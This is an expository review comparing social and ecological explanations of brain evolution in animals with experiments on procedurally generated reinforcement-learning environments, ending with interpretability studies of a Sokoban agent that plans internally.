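Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, compared two wild populations of *Neolamprologus brevis*, a small fish that shelters in empty snail shells. At one site, shells cover the lake floor and the fish live close together. At the other, 14 kilometres away, the shells lie more than ten metres apart and a male and female usually share one. Most earlier research had relied on stand-ins for social interaction, such as group size, but Ma and colleagues filmed 17 fish and counted their behaviours. Fish at the crowded site had about six neighbours within half a metre, compared with about one at the sparse site, and interacted roughly seven times as often. The two populations fed at similar rates.

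The researchers then measured the brains of 43 other fish from the same places. At average body weight, fish from the crowded site had 17.1 percent larger brains. Relative to the rest of the brain, their telencephalon, a forebrain region involved in recognising others and making social decisions, was about 15 percent larger. Their hypothalamus, which regulates hormones, was about 10 percent smaller.

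The fish belong to one species and share a body plan, a way of feeding and nearly all of their evolutionary history, so the comparison does not need to correct for differences in these. Their similar feeding rates also suggest that the crowded fish did not have more energy available for their brains, although 17 fish are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

However, the 43 brains come from only two populations, so they provide only one comparison. Any other difference between the two sites, such as the number of predators, could explain the result. Causation could also run the other way, since fish with larger brains might cope better with crowding.

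The brains of the two *N. brevis* populations may differ because of the conditions the fish lived in rather than because of evolution. Fish produce new brain cells throughout life, and their surroundings affect how their brains grow. *Evolutionary ecology of intraspecific brain size variation* (2013) cites experiments in which captivity reduced the brain size of guppies and a single rock in the tank enlarged the cerebellum of very young salmon. In *Social isolation affects intra‐specific interaction behaviour* (2022), salmon reared alone had smaller cerebella than salmon reared in groups. Rearing the offspring of both *N. brevis* populations in identical tanks would help show whether the difference evolved.

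Triki, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Social complexity affects cognitive abilities but not brain structure*, kept adult female guppies for six months in groups of three, in groups of six, or in mixed groups of three guppies with three fish of another species. Guppies from both kinds of larger group were better at reversal learning, a test of flexibility in which the colour that used to signal food stops doing so and another colour takes over. Companions of another species seemed to work as well as other guppies. Guppies from the larger groups were no better at learning the first colour or at a test of self-control, and the researchers found no significant effect on the size of the brain or its main regions. The fish were already mature when the experiment began, so company earlier in life might still affect brain size.

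### Home ranges and social life in carnivores

Carnivores include solitary tigers and spotted hyenas, which live in ranked societies. Michaud, Toussaint and Gilissen (2022) compared 124 land carnivore species in *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size*, using 13 ecological, environmental, social and physiological variables. In the best model, relative brain size rose with the size of an animal's home range and fell with the size of the species' geographic range. Together the two explained about 12 percent of the variation in relative brain size. The model included neither group size nor a score for group type and hierarchy.

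The home-range result fits Milton's idea that animals need to remember where food is. The geographic-range result is harder to interpret as a selection pressure. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a small brain needs less energy, which helps a species settle in new places where food is scarce or unreliable. The predictors also differed between families. In the dog family they were the same two as in the whole order, in cats only geographic range, and in the weasel family litter size and temperature. The sample included fewer than 30 species from each family, so chance may account for some of the differences.

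Chambers and colleagues used the same methods on 85 carnivores as on their primates and found no support for a social effect in the carnivores. They concluded that ecology, especially home range, appears to shape carnivore brains, but their evidence for this is mixed. For the whole brain, the best social and ecological models fitted about equally well, and apart from body mass, only the number of offspring per year was a significant predictor in the preferred models. Home range was significant only for the cerebellum, and not in every model.

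An earlier analysis had linked sociality to brain size in carnivores. Swanson, Holekamp and colleagues (2012) point out in *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* that the link vanished when other researchers removed the dog family. They also note that bears and the weasel family have fairly large brains, although most of them are not social. Swanson and colleagues found no link between sociality and whole-brain size either. But more social species had a relatively larger cerebrum, which includes the neocortex, and a relatively smaller cerebellum. Because these differences are in opposite directions, a measure of the whole brain could miss them.

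Boch, Karadachka and colleagues (2026), in *Between-species variation in neocortical sulcal anatomy of the carnivoran brain*, mapped the main grooves of the cortex in 26 species and found an extra groove at the front of the brain in wolves, African wild dogs and other highly social members of the dog family. Foxes lacked it, but so did lions and meerkats, which also live in groups. The groove may therefore have more to do with these dogs' ancestry than with social life in general.

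### What counts as social

The social hypothesis has more support across the literature than it does in cephalopods or carnivores. *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) combined 584 effect sizes from 103 studies covering 17 orders of animals. It found support in comparisons between and within species and in studies of development. The effect did not differ significantly between studies that measured brains and those that measured performance on cognitive tests, or between different measures of sociality.

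Basava and colleagues list several exceptions to the positive average. Solitary African mole-rats have larger brains than social ones, and solitary reptiles have larger brains relative to body size than social reptiles. Among whales and dolphins, species that live in medium-sized groups have the largest brains. For their meta-analysis, Speechley and colleagues collected tests of the social hypothesis, so their result suggests that social life matters but not that it matters more than finding food. Most of the studies were of primates, other mammals and birds, and the only invertebrates were a few insects.

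Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018), in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, report that Australian magpies in larger groups do better on cognitive tests. Like the guppy experiment, this supports the hypothesis with evidence of what animals can do, which is closer to the question of planning than brain volume is. The finding doesn't establish whether the ability evolved under social pressure or developed through living in a group.

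Researchers also use "social" for very different ways of life. A school of squid counts as social in the cephalopod data, but biologists know little about how its members interact, and swimming together need not involve keeping track of rivals and allies as primates do. The crowded *N. brevis* quarrel with and follow their neighbours but don't form stable groups, while most of the "less social" fish live with a mate. Under some versions of the social brain hypothesis, pair bonds are especially demanding, so the isolated pairs might be expected to have the larger brains.

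The social complexity scale used by Chambers and colleagues ranks solitary animals lowest, followed by those that live in pairs, those in groups that split and rejoin, and those that always live in groups. The order of the last two is debatable, since an animal whose companions come and go may have more to remember about them.

Members of an insect colony are usually close relatives that divide the work, so a worker that specialises in one job might need a smaller brain than an insect that has to do everything for itself. In some species, though, each worker moves through all the jobs as it ages, and in others the division of labour changes as the colony grows. According to Basava and colleagues, tests of the social brain hypothesis in insects have given inconsistent results, perhaps partly because colonies differ in these ways.

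## Procedurally generated environments from Procgen to XLand

Biologists can seldom change one feature of a species' surroundings and wait for its brain to evolve, but AI researchers can run a similar experiment on neural networks. Procedural generation uses an algorithm to make as many game levels as they need, so they can train the same kind of network on ten times as many levels, keep everything else the same and measure the difference.

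A program generates a level by making a series of pseudo-random choices determined by a number called a seed, so the same seed always gives the same level and a new seed almost always gives a new one. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game with levels generated this way. Its program picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then the number of sections in the level, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The player's character starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle.

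An agent cannot memorize levels it has never seen, so training on a steady supply of new ones favors rules that transfer, such as jumping when an obstacle is near. Similarly, an inherited route to food helps an animal only if the food stays in the same place for many generations, while a rule for finding food can work in a forest the animal's ancestors never saw.

### How many levels an agent needs

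Cobbe, Klimov and their colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, all for the same number of steps. They then tested the agents on new levels without further training, and ran a similar experiment on random mazes. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Training levels | CoinRun: training levels | CoinRun: new levels | Mazes: training levels | Mazes: new levels |
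|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

With 100 training levels, the CoinRun agents were almost perfect on the levels they had trained on but failed about a third of the new ones. With 8,000 training levels, this gap nearly disappeared. In the mazes, the gap was still about 12 points with 16,000 training levels. The maze agents saw only a small patch around themselves and needed memory to explore well, which may be why they required more variety in their training levels.

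The CoinRun scores in the table come from the larger of two networks. The smaller one scored only 87.6 on new levels after training on 16,000, so the same variety of training levels affected the two networks differently.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 16 games, known together as Procgen. According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Procgen usually places objects at random among the valid positions, and several games build their layouts with cellular automata, which are simple rules applied repeatedly to a grid. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on.

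In another experiment, the Procgen team trained agents on levels in a fixed order. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that agents given standard training on a few hundred levels still performed significantly worse on new levels than on their training levels in all 16 games.

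These experiments show that variety makes agents learn rules that transfer, but those rules need not involve planning. In CoinRun, an agent can do well by running to the right and timing its jumps. In a maze without loops, an agent can eventually reach the goal by following the left-hand wall. In the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, thousands of CoinRun levels may count as only a few versions of the environment if one set of reflexes works in nearly all of them.

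Procgen is also poorly suited to studying planning because its designers wanted success to depend mainly on recognizing objects and making the right movements, with little need for memory. Larger networks did better on new levels, but this may only reflect better visual processing, much as large optic lobes may account for some of the brain size of cuttlefish.

A generator can also keep important features constant. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) found that agents trained on generated levels could overfit to the kind of level the generator produced. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned to go right scores as well as one that has learned to seek the coin, and adding more levels of the same kind would not distinguish them.

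### Worlds, goals and other players in XLand

DeepMind's XLand varies the goal as well as the layout. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a 3D simulation in which each task consists of a world, a goal for every player, and the policies that control the other players.

The program builds a world by fitting together floor tiles and ramps so that players can move between them, then adds movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. A nine-by-nine-tile world has more than 10<sup>16</sup> possible layouts. Goals combine simple relations such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding" with *and*, *or* and *not*. One goal might be either to hold a purple sphere near a yellow one or to see an opponent who is not holding the yellow one. The agent receives a description of its goal but cannot see its reward or the other players'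 goals.

Most random tasks would be too easy or too hard to learn from, so the researchers filtered them during training. They ran the current agent and an agent that acted at random ten times each on a proposed task, and kept the task only if

1. the current agent rarely got a high score,
2. it reliably did better than the random agent, and
3. the random agent did badly.

As the agent improved, different tasks passed the filter. The researchers trained several agents in parallel and adjusted the filter's thresholds by copying those of the more successful agents with slight changes. In one experiment, removing the filter lowered the agent's score at the tenth percentile of games, a measure of how it does on hard games, by about 65 percent.

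XLand is only partly ecological, because every training task in the 2021 study included one or two other players. Their goals could match the agent's, conflict with them or be unrelated. Some of these players stood still or moved at random, and others were the best agents from earlier rounds of training. As training went on, the filter selected stronger opponents and more competitive games. An improvement in the final agent could come from varied terrain, varied goals, better opponents or a combination of these.

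XLand's social demands are limited by primate standards, though. The design doesn't let agents build relationships with other players over many episodes. In one test, the agent had to lead a player that was following it onto a particular floor, but never succeeded. Stooke and colleagues attributed this to a lack of theory of mind. After 30 minutes of extra training on the task, the agent succeeded consistently.

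### What the XLand agent did within an episode

The final agent scored at least some reward in every test task that a human could solve. In one task, it had to arrange three cubes so that the purple one was near both the black and yellow ones, but those two were apart from each other. It moved the cubes, looked at them and moved them again for most of a minute. It stopped when they were arranged correctly, although it could not see that it was earning a reward.

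In another test, the agent had to reach a higher floor with no ramp available. It threw objects about until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. This looks like tool use, though Stooke and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that the agent had a habit of moving objects around when it did not know what to do. It failed when it had to build several ramps. It also walked into inescapable chasms, which its training worlds did not contain.

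The researchers also grouped the network's internal states into clusters and checked what each cluster had in common. From the clusters they could tell whether the agent was holding something, whether it was earning a reward and whether it expected a high one. These findings describe the agent's present situation and the reward it expected, but not a sequence of future actions.

The agent also estimated the reward it would get from pursuing each alternative in a goal. In one episode, it was carrying a black pyramid towards an orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. Its estimate for putting the pyramid beside the sphere rose sharply, and it did that instead. This is some evidence that the agent chose among options by predicted value, which is part of what Hubinger and colleagues mean by optimization. However, the researchers had built the module that made these comparisons, so the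 episode is weak evidence that a varied environment leads networks to develop such a module.

### Learning the rules of a new task

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) varied XLand's rules as well. In one task, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The program could hide some or all of these rules from the agent, which then had to discover them by experiment.

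The Adaptive Agent got between one and six tries at each training task. Each try lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The task then reset, but the agent kept its memory. In tests the network's parameters did not change, so anything the agent learned about a new task had to be in its memory.

One version trained without other players, so it separates ecological from social pressures better than the 2021 agent does. Its score improved with more tries on over 80 percent of 1,000 new tasks. It also improved about as fast as human players on 30 hand-designed tasks, though the humans complained of lag. In a typical task, it tried different pairs of objects, found one that worked, and collected that pair more quickly on the next try.

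Several changes to the training regime made a difference:

- **Task selection.** Choosing tasks near the limit of the agent's ability worked much better than choosing at random. The best method kept an archive of tasks on which the agent seemed to fall furthest short of what it could achieve.
- **Variety.** Agents that trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new ones than agents that trained on 200 million, and the larger network gained more from the bigger pool.
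- **Memory.** A standard recurrent network failed to adapt. Adding attention, which lets a network look up particular past moments, fixed most of the problem.

Bigger networks had a greater advantage in more varied environments, which resembles the ecological hypothesis. The memory result is closer to Milton's version of that hypothesis than to any explanation based on planning.

Bauer and colleagues describe the agent's exploration as "hypothesis-driven", but simply trying untested pairs and repeating what worked would produce much the same behaviour. Improvement over several tries is also weaker evidence of search than the Sokoban agent's improvement with extra computation, because each try gives the agent new information.

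If someone found plans inside Adaptive Agent, the reason might be its learning algorithm rather than the variety of its tasks. The algorithm also trained the network to predict rewards and its own likely actions up to four steps ahead, which could encourage it to represent the future in any environment.

The team trained a second version on a mixture of solo tasks and tasks for two players with the same goal, using self-play to supply its partners. Pairs of copies learned to divide the work, for example by passing objects over a wall. More tries improved performance in almost 90 percent of new tasks. This does not show that training with partners made the agent more adaptable than the solo version, because the second version also had a larger network and different training tasks. The researchers warn against comparing results across their experiments.

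### Environments that adapt to the learner

In XLand, the program generates tasks and then selects those that suit the agent. Two other systems go further and create new environments based on how well the agents are doing.

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) trained simulated two-legged walkers to cross ground with gaps, stumps and rough patches. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) describes the algorithm as three steps. POET makes altered copies of environments that their current walkers can handle, trains a walker in each, and tests every walker in every environment. If a walker from another environment does better than the current one, a copy of it takes over.

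POET solved courses that the researchers could not solve by training a walker on them directly or by making one course gradually harder. Moving walkers between courses was important because a gait learned on one kind of ground was sometimes a good starting point for another. *Enhanced POET* (2020) notes that the method's wider potential was hard to judge in such a simple test world.

PAIRED, from Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, uses three learners. An adversary designs a maze, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each try to solve it. The adversary's reward is

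$$\text{regret} = U(\pi^A) - U(\pi^P)$$

where *U*(π<sup>A</sup>) is the antagonist's score and *U*(π<sup>P</sup>) is the protagonist's. As an invented example, if the antagonist scores 0.9 and the protagonist 0.2, the adversary gets 0.7. If it walls off the goal, both agents score zero and so does the adversary. It also gets nothing for a maze that both solve equally well. The adversary therefore does best with mazes that are possible but that the protagonist cannot yet solve. An adversary rewarded only for the protagonist's failure would have every reason to make impossible ones. Agents trained with PAIRED did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random layouts or against that simpler kind of adversary.

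POET and PAIRED fall between ecological and social pressure. As in Humphrey's ratchet, the challenge grows as the learner improves, but the learner has no rival to watch, deceive or ally with. PAIRED's adversary has its own objective, but it acts only by designing the maze. Humphrey's account combines escalating difficulty with social life, while these systems separate the two. Ecological challenges can also escalate in nature, since trees and leaf-eating animals both evolve.

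Neither result is evidence of internal planning. Walking over rough ground may need only good reflexes, and an agent can get better at unfamiliar mazes by learning better rules for exploring them.

### Seasons, patchy food and the climate of early humans

Procgen draws each level independently, so remembering where things were in one level doesn't help the agent in the next. It therefore rewards learning general rules much more than remembering places, while a habitat such as Milton's tropical forest rewards both.

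*Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2020) proposes designing AI environments around theories of human evolution. Several of these theories concern East Africa's Rift Valley, where the climate was unstable while early humans were evolving. One theory is that this instability, rather than any single change such as the spread of savanna, favoured adaptable species. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier point out that conditions should change fast enough between generations to make adaptability useful, but slowly enough for some inherited behaviour to keep working.

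*Grounding an Ecological Theory of Artificial Intelligence in Human Evolution* (Nisioti, Jodogne-del Litto and Moulin-Frier, 2021) links how an environment changes to the kind of behaviour it favours. A constant environment favours fixed innate behaviour, while a varying one can favour innate rules for switching between behaviours. Learning is advantageous when conditions change noticeably between generations but slowly within a lifetime.

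Their account fits the experiments above well if we treat training as evolution and an episode as a lifetime. In Procgen, the layout changes from level to level but the rules of each game stay the same, and agents learn fixed rules for responding to what they see. In Adaptive Agent's tasks, the rules change between episodes but stay the same within each one, and the agent learned to learn. But none of these three patterns requires an animal or an agent to look ahead.

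The 2021 proposal also calls for seasons, day and night, and a world large enough to contain different habitats. As a first step, the researchers adapted a grid world so that rainfall makes lakes grow and shrink, and food appears mostly near water. They predicted that standard agents would struggle with the changing climate. They expected agents trained to adapt to new tasks to struggle too, because that training usually presents tasks as independent samples, whereas each year's climate depends on the previous year's.

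The Flowers Team's *An ecological approach to Artificial Intelligence* describes a simpler simulation of evolution. Each simulated individual inherits a preferred climate, a mutation rate and a level of plasticity, meaning how well it tolerates other climates. Its fitness follows a bell curve centred on the preferred climate, and greater plasticity makes the curve wider but lower. An individual whose curve is twice as wide as another's is half as fit in the climate they both prefer, but about 15 times as fit in a climate three of the narrower curve's standard deviations away.

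Adaptability evolved when the climate varied over time or when the world contained many different habitats. Some conditions favoured plasticity and others favoured faster mutation, so variable environments did not always select for flexible individuals. Plasticity in this model is just an inherited number, so the simulation can suggest when flexibility is advantageous, but not whether an animal or a network would achieve it through memory, simple rules or planning.

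### Generated worlds and tasks since 2025

More recent systems use generative models to make the environments. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, produces a 3D world from a written description and updates it as a player moves. In November 2025 the company presented SIMA 2, an agent built on its Gemini model, and reported that the agent could follow instructions in Genie 3 worlds it had never seen. DeepMind also trained the agent further in newly generated worlds. Because a programmer no longer has to specify every object and rule in advance, the environments can vary much more than XLand's.

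Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on generated problems that a program can check. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators for puzzles and problems of adjustable difficulty. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), one model both sets coding problems and solves them. It gets no reward for setting a problem that it always or never solves, and otherwise gets more reward for harder ones. This resembles PAIRED's rule against impossible mazes, though PAIRED uses separate agents to design and solve the mazes.

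SIMA 2 and the *Absolute Zero* models are harder to interpret than Adaptive Agent as tests of ecological pressure because they started from language models already trained on a vast amount of human writing, including descriptions of people making plans. If such a model plans in a generated world, it may have learned to plan before training there. To measure what the generated tasks add, researchers would need to look for internal plans in the same model before and after training on those tasks, and compare it with a copy trained for as long on a small fixed set of tasks.

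## A Sokoban agent that learned to plan without opponents

The strongest evidence that non-social training can produce internal planning comes from agents trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. These agents trained alone, on levels that did not change as they improved. Researchers have decoded and edited the agents' plans and worked out much of how the networks construct them. Lookahead can therefore develop without the opponents that Humphrey thought had made it necessary for apes.

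### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

A standard level has four boxes and four targets among walls on an 8-by-8 grid. The player moves one square at a time, and moving into a box pushes it one square if the space beyond is empty. The player can't pull a box or push two at once. The agent gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for pushing a box onto a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for each step. It has about 120 steps per level.

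A box pushed into a corner stays there, so one careless push can make a level impossible. An agent that always pushes the nearest box to the nearest target may gain a point immediately but lose the chance to gain ten later. In a maze, by contrast, a wrong turn usually only wastes time. Sokoban also differs from Milton's forest because the agent can see the whole board and has no hidden food to remember.

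In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used a program to generate 900,000 training levels. For a medium-difficulty set, they generated new levels and kept only those that a trained agent had failed ten times. They then used a stronger agent to select 3,332 hard levels in the same way.

### A network with no built-in planner

The agent is model-free, meaning that its designers gave it neither a simulator of the game nor a search procedure. Its memory is laid out like the board, with each of three layers storing 32 numbers for every square. The network updates each square's numbers using those of the square and its neighbours, and it applies the same rule across the whole board. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. It keeps its memory from one move to the next.

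Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to handle unfamiliar levels, learn from relatively few examples and benefit from extra thinking time. Their agent solved 99 percent of new levels from the ordinary set. Its success rate fell by only 3.5 percent on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained on levels with four. When the researchers made it wait up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5 percent more of the medium levels. A recurrent network whose memory was not arranged as a grid gained nothing from waiting.

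Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, later found that the agent also gives itself extra time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowered its score. Most of these circles came in the first five steps of a level, when the agent's plan was still poor. Forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the team trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, those agents replaced much of their circling with standing still.

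### Decoding the plan

Bush and colleagues trained their own copy of the agent, ran it on 3,000 levels and recorded what it did. They then trained linear probes on the 32 numbers that one layer stored for each square. The probes predicted which way the agent would next step onto the square and which way it would next push a box off it. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never.

The researchers tested the probes on another 1,000 levels. Because the right answer for most squares is "never", a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore used F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. A perfect score is 1. The table gives the scores for the second layer and for a baseline probe whose only input was what was on the square.

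| Future event | Up | Down | Left | Right | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushed off: network | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Box pushed off: baseline | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Agent steps on: network | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Agent steps on: baseline | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.90 |

This baseline is easy to beat because the contents of one square give little information about a route. When the probes could also use the eight surrounding squares, the baseline's scores for box directions rose to about 0.4, while the network's scores hardly changed. The network had evidently gathered information from elsewhere on the board and stored the result at the square where it would be needed.

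The plan is more like arrows on a map than a list of moves. Bush and colleagues also tried to predict the agent's actions one to ten steps ahead from all the activations in a layer, but did only slightly better than a baseline that used the board. By contrast, the arrows for boxes let a probe used by Taufeeque and colleagues in 2024 predict more than 90 percent of box moves 50 steps ahead on hard levels.

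### One small level

The level below is a simplified version of a design that Bush and colleagues used to test the agent's foresight. `#` marks a wall, `$` a box, `.` a target and `@` the agent.

```
#######
###.###
###$###
### ###
###.###
#  $  #
#  @  #
#######
```

If the agent moves up, it pushes the lower box onto a target and gains a point. The box then blocks the corridor, so the agent can never get behind the upper box, and the level is lost. To solve the level, the agent has to walk round to the left of the lower box and push it right, out of the way. It can then enter the corridor, push the upper box onto its target, and come back to push the lower box onto the target at the entrance. This takes 17 moves.

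The researchers built 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths. In examples with the longest corridor, the decoded plan at first had the agent walk straight into the nearest box and block the entrance. While the researchers held the agent still, its planned route grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. Once the route reached the entrance, the plan changed, and the agent pushed the box aside.

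Longer corridors required more thinking. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one when it was 6, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. Every four extra squares took about one more step, as they would if the route grew across the board at a steady rate.

Bush and colleagues could also supply the missing part of the plan themselves. To edit a square, they added the probe's direction for the desired event to the network's memory of that square:

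$$g' = g + w_k$$

Here *g* is the list of 32 numbers for the square, and *w*<sub>k</sub> is the probe's list of weights for event *k*, such as "a box will move right". In the level above, they could write "the agent will step up" at the corridor entrance, as if the planned route had already reached it, or "the box will move right" at the lower box. They tried both kinds of edit on 200 similar levels, none of which the agent could solve without waiting. Each kind let the agent solve some of them immediately, but the success rate depended on which layer they edited and how strongly.

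### Making the agent take a worse route

Edits that help an agent might work by disturbing a bad habit rather than by changing a plan, so Bush and colleagues also tried to make the agent choose a worse route. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers wrote "never" on the squares of the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, and counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

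| Edited layer | Walking route: probe | Walking route: random | Box route: probe | Box route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits used untrained probes, and their success varied greatly. For walking routes at layers 2 and 3, the spread is so wide that at least one of the five random probes must have worked in most levels. Just disrupting the short route can therefore sometimes send the agent the long way round. The box edits at layer 3 are more convincing, because random edits there almost never worked.

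In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on ordinary difficult levels instead of specially built ones. Changing the agent's planned direction for a box had the intended effect 49.3 percent of the time. Some pushes would have ruined the level, so they also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, which raised the figure to 82.5 percent. Changing the agent's planned walking direction worked only 20.7 percent of the time, even by this more generous measure. The agent seems to plan mainly where the boxes should go and then work out its own path from that plan.

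### How the network finds a route

In the decoded plans, some paths extend forwards from boxes while others extend backwards from targets, until they meet. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search. If each position allows *b* moves and a solution takes *d* moves, a search from one end may examine about *b*<sup>*d*</sup> sequences, while two searches that meet in the middle examine about 2*b*<sup>*d*/2</sup>. With three choices and ten moves, that is 486 instead of 59,049. The network extends many paths in parallel, so its main saving is probably time.

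Bush and colleagues also saw the network revise plans that would not have worked. In some levels it at first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then assigned one of them to another target a few ticks later. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way round it. When they removed a wall, opening a shortcut, it sometimes kept to the old route.

This account of the algorithm rested on watching plans develop. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found much of the mechanism in the network's weights. They inspected all 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square, and identified 59 that carried planned paths. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will move right. The network builds a route in four steps:

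1. It marks the first squares of possible paths next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each path a square at a time. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The researchers tested these labels by repeatedly wiping what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Wiping the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37. Wiping a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and the agent then solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards (counting the outer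 walls). Four other networks trained from different random starting points had similar path-extending weights.

### Does the agent have its own objective?

In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the Sokoban agent is a mesa-optimizer, with an objective represented inside it. They argue that the values in the path channels work as scores. Targets raise a path's score, obstacles lower it, and the network follows the higher-scoring path.

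A year earlier, Taufeeque and colleagues, an overlapping team, had instead concluded with low confidence that the agent did not search by comparing whole plans. They looked for a value attached to each competing plan and could not find one. The amount of thinking time that a level required was also unrelated to the number of positions a standard search algorithm had to examine. The two studies are easier to reconcile if the network scores pieces of a route square by square, because a probe for the value of a complete plan could miss those scores.

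It is less clear what the scores measure. The training reward penalizes every step, but the values in the path channels do not reflect the length of a route. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route is the first to connect a box to a target. The 2025 team exploited this to make the agent take the longer route. The network's scores therefore differ from its training reward, though the difference is harmless in this case.

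Bush and colleagues suggest that the network is simply searching for ways to connect boxes to targets. When they gave the network levels without an agent, where nothing could move and no reward was possible, it still planned routes from boxes to targets. In some of these levels the plan later disappeared, and they could not explain why.

Whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer depends on how explicit its objective has to be. It qualifies if a learned tendency to join boxes to targets is enough. A stricter definition would require an objective separate from the search, so that changing the objective would direct the same search toward a different goal. Researchers could test for this by attaching the network's internal signal for a target to another kind of object and checking whether the network plans routes to it.

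### Levels, architecture and irreversible moves

The main Sokoban agents had a recurrent network well suited to grids and trained on a huge variety of levels with irreversible moves. Any of these factors might have been important for planning, and the available comparisons only partly separate their effects.

Guez and colleagues varied the number of training levels. With 10,000 levels, their main network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while a smaller version did 33.5 points worse. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels also did worse on their training levels than networks trained on more, whereas the CoinRun agents did best on their training levels when the set was smallest. The team suggests that larger sets help because they include more easy levels from which an agent can progress to harder ones. They measured only how many levels the agents solved.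 Probing the same network after training on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels would show whether variety affects planning itself.

They also compared architectures after a billion training steps.

| Network | Built-in planning structure | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, grid-shaped memory | No | 99% |
| Very deep, no memory (ResNet) | No | 96% |
| Simpler convolutional network | No | 92% |
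| Imagines future moves (I2A) | Yes | 84% |
| Recurrent, memory not a grid | No | 74% |
| Tree-shaped (ATreeC) | Yes | 57% |
| Value iteration network (VIN) | Yes | 56% |

Networks did not need a built-in planning structure to succeed, and the three that had one did relatively poorly. Memory was not essential either, since the ResNet came close to the recurrent network without it, although the ResNet needed about 26 times as many parameters.

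Bush and colleagues examined three more networks: a recurrent one with a single layer and nine ticks per move, another with nine layers and one tick, and a ResNet with no memory between moves. They could decode plans from all three and steer the networks by editing their internal representations. In the ResNet, the plan became more accurate from layer to layer, first for the boxes and then for the agent. Recurrence is therefore not required for internal planning in Sokoban. But all three networks store information about each square in a matching position, which makes routes on a grid easy to represent. A network without that layout might need a different method, or might not learn to plan at all.

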